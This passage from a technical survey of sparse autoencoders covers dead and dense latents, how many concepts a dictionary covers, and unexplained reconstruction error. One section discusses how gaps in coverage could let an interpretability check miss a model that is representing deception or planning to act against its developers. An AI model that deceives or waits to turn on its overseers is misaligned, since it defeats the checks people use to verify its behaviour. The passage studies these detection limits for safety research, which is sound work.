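| GPT-4, with remedies | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |
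| GPT-2 small, without remedies | 2 million | up to 90% | as few as 0.2 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had 32 times the nominal width of its smallest, but only 11 times the effective width, or number of live latents. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary had more live latents than Anthropic's largest at half the nominal width. Gao and colleagues measured the 90% share of dead latents on a much smaller subject model than the 7% share, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison.

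By the end of training, about two thirds of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead, so the encoder computed only zeros for them. Dead latents also raise the error. If the width law for GPT-4 held for another dictionary with $k=128$, losing 65% of its latents would raise the reducible error by about 26%. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents, and the GPT-4 result suggests they were right.

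### Preventing and reversing death

Resampling gives dead latents new weights at set points during training, usually aiming them at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run in their comparison SAEs for GPT-2 small. Resampling needs little extra computation, but someone has to choose the schedule, and latents resampled late in a run have little time left to train.

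A cheaper remedy works from the first step. The researcher sets each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, then lets the two change separately. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described this method at about the same time as Gao and colleagues, and McDougall and colleagues used it for Gemma 3. A short calculation suggests why it helps. If the current reconstruction has error $e$, a latent firing at strength $z$ changes the squared error by

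$$z^2 - 2z\,(e\cdot d_i)$$

With an unrelated encoder, the latent fires on activations that don't tend to point along $d_i$. The second term then averages near zero, so firing makes the reconstruction worse and training suppresses the latent. A matching encoder makes the latent fire mostly on activations that contain its direction. Initializing the encoder this way adds no computation to later training steps, and in Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small it also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

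Their other remedy, AuxK, is an additional loss that restores the missing gradient. After the live latents have produced $\hat{x}$, the strongest dead latents, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct the error that is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert (x-\hat{x}) - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction from the dead latents alone. Training adds this loss at a small weight, typically 1/32, so that dead latents learn to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This adds only about 10% to the computation, because both losses use the same encoder pass. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

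In tests on a 2-million-latent SAE for GPT-2 small, most of the improvement came from combining AuxK with the matched encoder. With either method, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally fell. A latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens counts as dead and receives AuxK's auxiliary gradient, which could move it away from a real but rare concept towards a more common source of error.

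Whether revived latents are interpretable remains largely untested. Gao and colleagues found that most latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs seemed interpretable, while for GPT-4 they reported that many randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. Neither finding distinguishes revived latents from those that never died. Average interpretability scores don't help either, because they exclude latents that never fire, which have no examples to score. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same score when one has 7% dead latents and the other 65%. A direct test would record which latents training revived and score them separately.

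### Dense latents as a training failure

Dense latents have the opposite problem. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The paper's counts imply that about 105 of the 16,000 latents in an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. These make up under 1% of the dictionary but account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token.

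Researchers had reasons to regard dense latents as failures. A latent that fires on a third of all text is hard to interpret from examples. McDougall and colleagues found that in SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, latents with higher firing rates were slightly less interpretable. They added a penalty on high firing rates to the usual sparsity penalty, and an aggressive version of the firing-rate penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

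Some SAEs do fail in this way. An SAE can reduce its error by learning the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small starting around $k=256$, and much stronger signs at $k=512$, where the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable and switching one off affected a wider spread of the model's predictions.

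Gao and colleagues found the same two densest latents in GPT-2 small SAEs trained in different ways. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in the passage, while the other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly near the start. Because the same pair appeared each time, it is unlikely to be an accident of training.

### Evidence that dense latents track real signals

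Sun and colleagues tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They trained an SAE on activations from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions its dense latents used, and trained a new SAE on the modified activations. If so, dense latents should have reappeared, but the new SAE had far fewer. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

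The control matched the number of latents but not necessarily the variance they carry, so removing any high-variance directions might have had the same effect. Sun and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that, apart from one pair that mostly reconstructs the direction of greatest variance, the dense latents lie mostly outside the top five directions of variance.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. For example, if $v$ is the direction for "late in the passage", one latent fires along $v$ and its partner along $-v$, and one of them may be active on almost any token. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a close opposite. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2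 2B, and with both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, using an automatic test for each.

| Kind | What it follows | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 | sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context-binding | which topic is current in a particular text | over 75% of topic changes under steering go the predicted way | mainly middle layers |
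| Nullspace | for some, the model's uncertainty about the next token | over 20% of the encoder direction lies where the output matrix barely responds | near the output |
| Alphabet | first letter of the next token | 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first letter | last layer |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | mainly early layers |
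| Principal component | direction of greatest variance | cosine similarity above 0.75 | across layers |

The nullspace latents have some of the best causal evidence. Their directions have almost no direct effect on the output matrix's result, which is a score for each token. They can still affect the prediction because the model rescales the final activation to a standard size before applying the matrix. Adding length in one of these directions therefore shrinks the rest of the activation, which also shrinks the differences between token scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, but halving the scores changes these to 73% and 27%. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of latents, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) fell. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the latents act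 through it. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

The context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with the usual assumption that a latent has the same meaning in every text. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activation along one latent or the other while the model continued a text, and a language model judged which topic the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a pair may mark whichever topic is active, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out an abstract meaning that nobody has identified.

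The six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents, and nearly all the work of interpreting them used one small model. Some of the remaining dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where a dense signal is real, a latent may not match it, because dense signals occur together so often that an SAE can reconstruct them equally well with latents that mix them. The evidence that activations contain dense structure is therefore stronger than the evidence that each dense latent is a feature. If the activations do contain a dense signal, the penalty on firing rates creates a problem, because an SAE prevented from using dense latents must split the signal among sparser ones or leave it in the reconstruction error.

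### A separate channel for dense structure

A 2026 proposal avoids this choice. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, add a small linear channel beside the SAE, so the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = \underbrace{U V x}_{\text{dense channel}} + \underbrace{W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}}_{\text{SAE}}$$

The matrix $V$ compresses the activation to $r$ numbers and $U$ expands them again, with no sparsity requirement. McDougall and colleagues use a related linear shortcut in their transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. The shortcut handles the simple part of the computation, and it lowered the error at the same L0.

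Deng and colleagues tested a channel with $r=24$ in two SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, comparing each with its ordinary version at matched sparsity. The channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. In both designs, small sets of latents became better at identifying known concepts, and switching off the latents for one concept interfered less with other concepts.

The channel mostly captured the directions of greatest variance and a few outlier dimensions. Removing what it captured multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, whereas removing the top 24 directions of variance, which are geometrically almost the same, multiplied it by 2.8. Small differences in direction evidently have a large effect on the loss. Removing the 787 sparse latents that best matched the channel multiplied the loss by only 2.9, which suggests that an ordinary SAE spreads this structure over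 very many latents.

Deng and colleagues also argue that the channel carries meaning. Removing it cut accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related latents made almost no difference. But removing the channel also raised the model's loss to 7.5 times its normal value. Guessing evenly among Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5, so if the normal loss is above 1.7, the damaged model does worse than random guessing. A model that damaged might fail at almost any task, so its failure at this one is weak evidence that the channel holds topic information specifically.

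L0 also leaves out the channel's 24 numbers, which are active on practically every token. Including them, an SAE with an L0 of 50 uses 74 numbers per token. The 24 numbers have no individual descriptions, and any mixture of them would work equally well with $U$ and $V$ adjusted to match. The remaining latents may be cleaner, but someone who reads only those latents would miss a component that the model cannot run without.

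## How many of a model's concepts a dictionary finds

A dictionary can lack a latent for the concept a researcher wants to study even if all its latents are alive. Coverage is the share of concepts on a given list for which the dictionary has at least one specific latent. Measuring it requires listing concepts that the subject model has learned and setting a rule for when a latent matches a concept.

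A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss many concepts, because reconstruction error is averaged over tokens and most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million, and leaving it out of the dictionary adds an error equal to 5% of the average variance each time it occurs. The omission raises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, so it would take 200,000 such omissions to raise the FVU by one percentage point.

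An SAE may also reconstruct a concept well without having a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would find none, although the reconstruction contains the information.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues could measure coverage directly because they created the features themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together. The most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. They then trained SAEs of four designs, giving each one the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

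All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up about 99%, so an SAE can do well on average while missing most of the features.

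Rarity does not explain the whole failure. When Korznikov's team made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. The artificial activations were also more crowded than real ones, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304. The recovery rates are therefore a poor guide to those of any real dictionary, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance with very low coverage.

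### The London boroughs test

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues started instead from families of concepts that people already use. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded which latents fired on the last token. Sonnet then described what each of the five strongest latents fires on, and a human rater decided whether any description specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. The description "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count, while "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

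Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so.

The true figure could be higher, because a latent that fired on an earlier token, or ranked sixth, would count as missing. It could also be lower, because the rule accepts a latent for part of a concept, so a latent for one neighbourhood could count as a match for its whole borough. The test also depends on written descriptions, which may be wrong.

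### The frequency threshold

Templeton's team ran a larger test of which concepts get latents, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated how common each was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. The search produced some false matches, for instance with the element lead.

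Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had latents, and elements that it mentioned rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts in all four categories, and the frequency at which latents began to appear was similar across them. The researchers summarised each dictionary by the frequency $f_{50}$ at which a concept has an even chance of having a latent. For all three dictionaries it was slightly below the inverse of the number of live latents:

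$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{live}}$$

The dictionary with about 1 million live latents had an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens. The largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, had the same chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 12 million. This frequency threshold scaled with the number of live latents rather than the total number of latents.

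When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They formed an S-shape on a logarithmic scale, so concepts a little below the threshold still have some chance of a latent. The test cannot show whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAE's training text or the one in Sonnet's, because the two were very similar. If the frequency in Sonnet's training text matters more, training an SAE on more examples of a rare concept may help less than the threshold suggests.

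### What rarer concepts would cost

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold may reflect Zipf's law, a pattern in which the $r$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. If the $r$-th most common concept occurs on a fraction $1/r$ of tokens, the 12-millionth occurs once in 12 million tokens, which is the measured threshold for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. Finding a concept ten times rarer would take about 120 million live latents, and finding one a hundred times rarer would take about 1.2 billion.

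To see what this does to coverage, suppose also that the model represents 1.2 billion concepts, and simplify the threshold to a sharp cutoff, so that a dictionary with $n$ live latents covers exactly the $n$ most common concepts. The average number of covered concepts on a token is

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

which is about 17 for 12 million latents and 21.5 for the full 1.2 billion.

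| Live latents | Rarest concept covered | Share of concepts covered | Share of occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | once in 1.2 million tokens | 0.1% | 68% |
| 12 million | once in 12 million tokens | 1% | 79% |
| 120 million | once in 120 million tokens | 10% | 89% |
| 1.2 billion | once in 1.2 billion tokens | 100% | 100% |

In this example, a dictionary that lacks 99% of the concepts still covers 79% of all concept occurrences. A dictionary ten times as wide contains ten times as many concepts but covers only about 2.3 more in the average token.

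Even with no dead latents, the widest dictionary would have about 12 trillion parameters at a single layer if the activations had 5,120 dimensions, as they do in Qwen3.5-27B. If 65% of its latents died, as in Anthropic's largest SAE, it would need a nominal width of about 3.4 billion. For its rarest concept to appear 1,000 times in training, it would need 1.2 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary.

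Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute then grows as the square of the width, so making the SAE 100 times wider takes 10,000 times as much compute. With the slower growth in tokens that Gao and colleagues measured, it would take about 2,000 times as much. But they measured how long the average error takes to settle, and common concepts dominate that average, so the 10,000-fold estimate seems more relevant to rare concepts.

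### How many concepts there might be

Developers have suggested totals in the same range or higher. OpenAI estimated that a frontier model has billions or trillions of concepts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more, compared with the more than 30 million that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. His count appears to include dead latents. Templeton's team gave no total but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of a full set. In its announcement of their results, Anthropic added that finding a full set with the same method would take vastly more compute than training the model had.

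These figures are estimates that rest partly on the assumption that a model has a separate feature for every concept it can discuss. The boroughs are the best evidence for that assumption, but Sonnet's ability to name Camden shows only that the information is somewhere in the model. The SAE reads a single layer, where the model might represent Camden as a combination of features for London, local government and a few others. If many rare concepts work like this, the model could have far fewer features than concepts, and most of the latents in a billion-latent dictionary would represent combinations of features.

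The threshold also may not hold at a billion live latents, which is more than 80 times the largest number Templeton's team tested. They measured it on three dictionaries, using concepts with common one-word names. Some evidence suggests that wider dictionaries keep adding new concepts. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes that has no counterpart in the smallest. However, wider dictionaries also split concepts that narrower ones already had, so the number of live latents is not a count of distinct concepts.

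A complete list of a model's features may not exist. Templeton and colleagues said they had no way to know when they had found every feature, and wondered whether that was the right way to think about the problem. They also thought it plausible that some features are manifolds, which take a continuous range of values. If a model represents historical dates along a curve, a dictionary could divide the curve into centuries, decades or single years, and none of these divisions would be the correct one. Concepts can also be subdivided with no obvious end, from bridges to the Golden Gate Bridge to its south tower in fog. A researcher can still measure how many of the London boroughs a dictionary covers, because that list is fixed, but the total number of features would depend on how finely the researcher chose to divide what the model represents.

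The coverage results are consistent with both views. Wider dictionaries would produce more matches whether the model's concepts form a long but finite list or can be divided endlessly, at least until a dictionary came close to covering the finite list.

### Why rare concepts matter for safety

Gaps in coverage are a particular problem when checking a model for dangerous behaviour. If no latent for deception fires, the model may not be representing deception, or the dictionary may lack the relevant latent, and the readout is the same either way. Amodei argues that researchers need to look inside models partly because a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive, but an internal check that depends on an incomplete dictionary could also miss deception.

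Broad versions of these concepts are common enough in ordinary text to have latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to secrecy, manipulation, and biological weapons, and a single latent for coups and treacherous turns. That last latent activates on a passage about a company acquisition and another about a prosecutor who need not keep a promise, so it seems to respond to betrayal in general. An AI system that waits for a chance to act against its developers is a much narrower concept, and the frequency threshold predicts that it would need a wider dictionary.

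The choice of training text can make the problem worse. The training text for Anthropic's SAEs included no conversations in the format that Sonnet uses with its users. If an SAE learns only concepts that are frequent enough in its training text, it could miss concepts that come up regularly when people use the model.

### Dictionaries for one subject

A dictionary can cover rare concepts without a billion latents if it is trained on text where they are common. A physics term might occur once in 100 million tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of physics papers. If the threshold rule held for both, covering the term would take 100,000 live latents with the physics text and 100 million with the general text.

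Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, built specialised SAEs on this principle. They took a small sample of text on a subject, retrieved similar passages from a large general corpus, and continued training an existing general SAE on those passages. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million and used it to adapt a 16,384-latent SAE for Google's Gemma 2B. At the same L0, the specialised SAE damaged the model's predictions on physics text less than an SAE that had continued training on the general corpus. This was true for both physics papers and physics questions and instructions. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, which did poorly on the questions and instructions.

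Muhamed's team measured how many of the tokens in physics papers each SAE covered. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promotes most strongly. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. This test is looser than Anthropic's, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept.

They also tried specialised SAEs on a practical task. A classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then switched off the latents most responsible for the classifier's use of gender and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives its lowest accuracy across these four groups, before and after retraining.

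| SAE | Latents | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialising the full-width SAE added 12.5 points, but only half a point remained after retraining. The narrow SAEs gained much more. Muhamed and colleagues made them by keeping an eighth of the general SAE's latents. This simulates a dictionary with serious gaps, but the result is probably worse than an SAE trained at that width. Coverage may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the specialised SAE also activated more latents on this task (908 compared with 602).

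Even within physics, ordinary training favours the common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE handles worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the usual loss on example $i$ and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, while the tilted loss is 2.43 at $t=1$ and 2.93 at $t=10$, close to the larger loss. With a large tilt, the physics SAE covered more rare tokens. A language model given descriptions of its latents also predicted more accurately when they would fire than it did for either the ordinary specialised SAE or the general one. The tilted SAE's latents were broader, which makes them better for detecting that something rare is present but worse for changing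 one specific behaviour.

Specialising an SAE in one subject usually makes it less general. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) adapted SAEs to United Nations debates and also tested them on general web text. A fully retrained SAE reconstructed the debates well but lost much of its ability to reconstruct general text. The paper's alternative method, which keeps the original SAE and trains additional latents for the new subject, preserved most of the general performance.

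*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes a stronger claim for narrow dictionaries, that one of reasonable size can learn every feature its subject requires. It concludes this because its SAEs, trained on medical text, leave little variance unexplained. It also finds their latents more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in *Gemma Scope* SAEs of the same width. But Korznikov and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt the conclusion, since low error did not guarantee coverage even when the dictionary had exactly the right size. Checking a list of medical concepts one by one, as Anthropic did with the boroughs, would be a better test.

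Specialised SAEs also require someone to choose the subject in advance, whereas Templeton and colleagues valued SAEs partly because they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Muhamed and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative starting sample can produce an SAE that misses the relevant concepts. This problem is manageable for physics or medicine but harder to manage for deception by an AI system, where researchers may not know what the relevant text looks like.

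## The part of the activations that stays unexplained

When an SAE has no latent for a concept, that concept adds to the SAE's reconstruction error. A wider dictionary could in principle remove this error by including the missing latent, but other parts of the error may remain at any width. Researchers call everything that an SAE leaves unexplained its dark matter. Muhamed and colleagues used the term for rare concepts that a general SAE has not yet learned. It can also mean structure that no sparse sum of directions captures, such as noise.

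Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, separate these two sources of error and add a third, the SAE's own mistakes:

$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{features not yet learned}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{not a sparse sum}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Introduced}(x)}_{\text{the SAE's mistakes}}$$

The SAE has learned the $m$ most common features. Each of the others has a direction $y_i$ and a strength $w_i$ that is zero on most tokens. The last term covers features that the SAE has learned imperfectly, with a slightly wrong direction or the wrong strength on a particular token. This scheme doesn't suit feature manifolds well, because a wider dictionary can keep covering a curve more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found this with points on a circle.

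### Predicting the error from the activation

Nobody can observe the three terms separately in a real model, so Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They used 329 released SAEs, from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and from Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit the regressions and the rest to test them.

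For each SAE they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error vector, and split the error accordingly:

$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat{x}-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The regression also has a constant term, omitted here. In a separate regression they predicted only the squared length of the error.

Their abstract reports that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) are linearly predictable. In the detailed results, the regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, with lower values for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0. They explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length, with the lowest values in the first few and last few layers.

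The SAE reconstructions in *Gemma Scope* are about 10% too short, and a linear map could predict that part of the error just by scaling the activation. If the map did only that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. The length of the error is also hard to predict from simpler information. Except in the first few layers, the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss all predicted it much worse than the full activation did.

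Missing features would make the error predictable in this way. Suppose the model uses three perpendicular features and the SAE has learned the first two. For $x=(3,1,2)$ it returns (2.8, 1.1, 0), so the error is (0.2, −0.1, 2), with a squared length of 4.05. A matrix that keeps the third number of $x$ and sets the others to zero predicts an error of (0, 0, 2). Subtracting this prediction leaves a nonlinear error of (0.2, −0.1, 0), with a squared length of 0.05.

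The squared length of the error can be predicted similarly. If two perpendicular missing features always fire at strengths 2 and 3, the squared length is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. Multiplying the first strength by 2 and the second by 3, then adding the results, gives exactly these values. If the strengths vary or the directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate.

Overlapping directions also make the split harder to interpret. In the three-direction dictionary from the first section, $d_3$ equals $-0.6\,d_1-0.8\,d_2$. A linear rule that returns zero when no concept is present, and zero for $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone, must also return zero for $d_3$. If the SAE lacked a latent for concept 3, part of that ordinary missing feature would therefore count as nonlinear error. "Nonlinear" here means only that the regression failed, not that the model stores something along a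 curve. Conversely, dense structure can be linearly predictable if it occupies its own part of the space.

Engels and colleagues tested the split on artificial data with a known answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, passed them through the SAE again, hid some of its latents and added noise. Their estimate of the dense term had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to its output. But the method failed when they built the data from random directions instead of SAE latents. The method works only if the missing features are arranged much like those the SAE has found, which is plausible but unproven.

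### The error at unlimited width

Gao and colleagues inferred an error floor from the shape of their scaling curves, and Engels and colleagues investigated what it consists of. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAEs of different widths with an L0 of about 60. The linear error shrank as the dictionary widened, while the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. They fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear error and a power law plus a constant to the total error. The constant was higher than the horizontal line, so some linear error would remain even at infinite width.

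Only the linear error falls as the SAE learns more features, so Engels and colleagues conclude that the missing features must be part of the linear error. The table illustrates the resulting three components with invented values. All values outside the last column are shares of the activations' total variance.

| Dictionary width | Total error | Missing features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Share of error linearly predictable |
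|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 0.18 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 17% |

In this example, a dictionary of unlimited width has no missing features but still leaves 60% of the narrowest dictionary's error. The error that remains is also less predictable, even though the nonlinear error hasn't grown, which would explain why the real regressions did worse on wider SAEs.

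The flat line covers only a 64-fold range of widths. Over that range, an error proportional to the −0.02 power of the width would fall by just 8%. Engels and colleagues also found that the nonlinear error decreased somewhat with width at the earlier and later layers they checked, though few SAEs were available for those layers. One possible reason is that more of the missing features at those layers overlap with learned ones, so the regression misclassifies them.

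The floor also depends on sparsity. Nonlinear error fell as L0 rose, much as the irreducible term in Gao and colleagues' formula falls as $k$ increases. So even the unlimited-width estimate holds only for dictionaries limited to about 60 latents per token, not for sparse descriptions in general.

### Large dictionaries fail where small ones do

Wider SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as narrower ones. A wider SAE could lower average error by fixing some tokens completely or by reducing the error slightly almost everywhere. To distinguish these, Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplied the narrower one's squared error on each token by a single constant, and checked how well this predicted the wider one's error. The predictions were good for all pairs, though they got worse as the difference in width increased.

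The researchers suggest that the dense term and the SAE's mistakes change little with width and account for most of the error on each token once the dictionary is large. When they plotted the linear and nonlinear error separately for 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as width increased, while the nonlinear error on each token mostly stayed the same. The forecast of the larger SAE's error also improved when it used the size of the nonlinear error along with the smaller SAE's total error, which reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%. A team could use such a forecast to identify the passages that a large SAE will handle badly before training it.

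Tokens that are hard for SAEs to reconstruct may also be hard for other sparse methods. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared an SAE with Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active units. The sizes of their errors were correlated across about 10,000 tokens in Pythia-160M, a small model. The paper suggests that sparse methods don't match the way the model arranges its information, but a simpler possibility it mentions is that both methods miss very rare features.

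### How different the nonlinear error is

If the nonlinear error contains few missing features, a new SAE should have trouble finding features in it. Engels and colleagues took one SAE with 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B then described 1,000 random latents from each new SAE and used the descriptions to predict when those latents would fire. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the SAE trained on linear error.

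Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. If the linear error were mostly a sparse sum of missing features, I would expect an SAE to explain more than 46% of it. The nonlinear error evidently contains something an SAE can learn. The two errors differed more clearly in a third test, where the squared length of the linear error was much easier to predict from the activation than that of the nonlinear error.

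Both linear and nonlinear error affect the subject model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each kind back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much this reduced the spliced loss. The reduction was roughly proportional to the size of the error, though linear error may have had a slightly larger effect for its size. It is less clear whether nonlinear error carries specific information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a grammatical circuit in Gemma 2 2B that stops working when researchers remove the SAE errors from it, but does not test which kind of error the circuit depends on.

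The researchers next tried to reduce the nonlinear error with a better encoder, gradient pursuit. An ordinary encoder chooses all the latents for an activation in one step, while gradient pursuit adds them one at a time and adjusts their strengths, keeping the decoder directions fixed. With the same number of latents per token, it reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

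This result counts somewhat against the hypothesis that nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes, because gradient pursuit should correct many wrong latent strengths. The hypothesis could still be true, since gradient pursuit would not correct slightly wrong decoder directions or errors caused by the limit on active latents, but the encoder does not seem to be the main problem.

Information from earlier in the model helped more. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, and *Gemma Scope* has SAEs for all three. Each SAE's reconstruction predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear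 error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction. Most of the error remained unexplained in every case.

### Comparing SAE errors with random ones

Before anyone had split the error this way, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, asked whether the error does more damage than its size would suggest. He used SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens of text. He replaced each activation either with its reconstruction, at distance $\epsilon$ from the activation, or with a random point at the same distance. He measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change.

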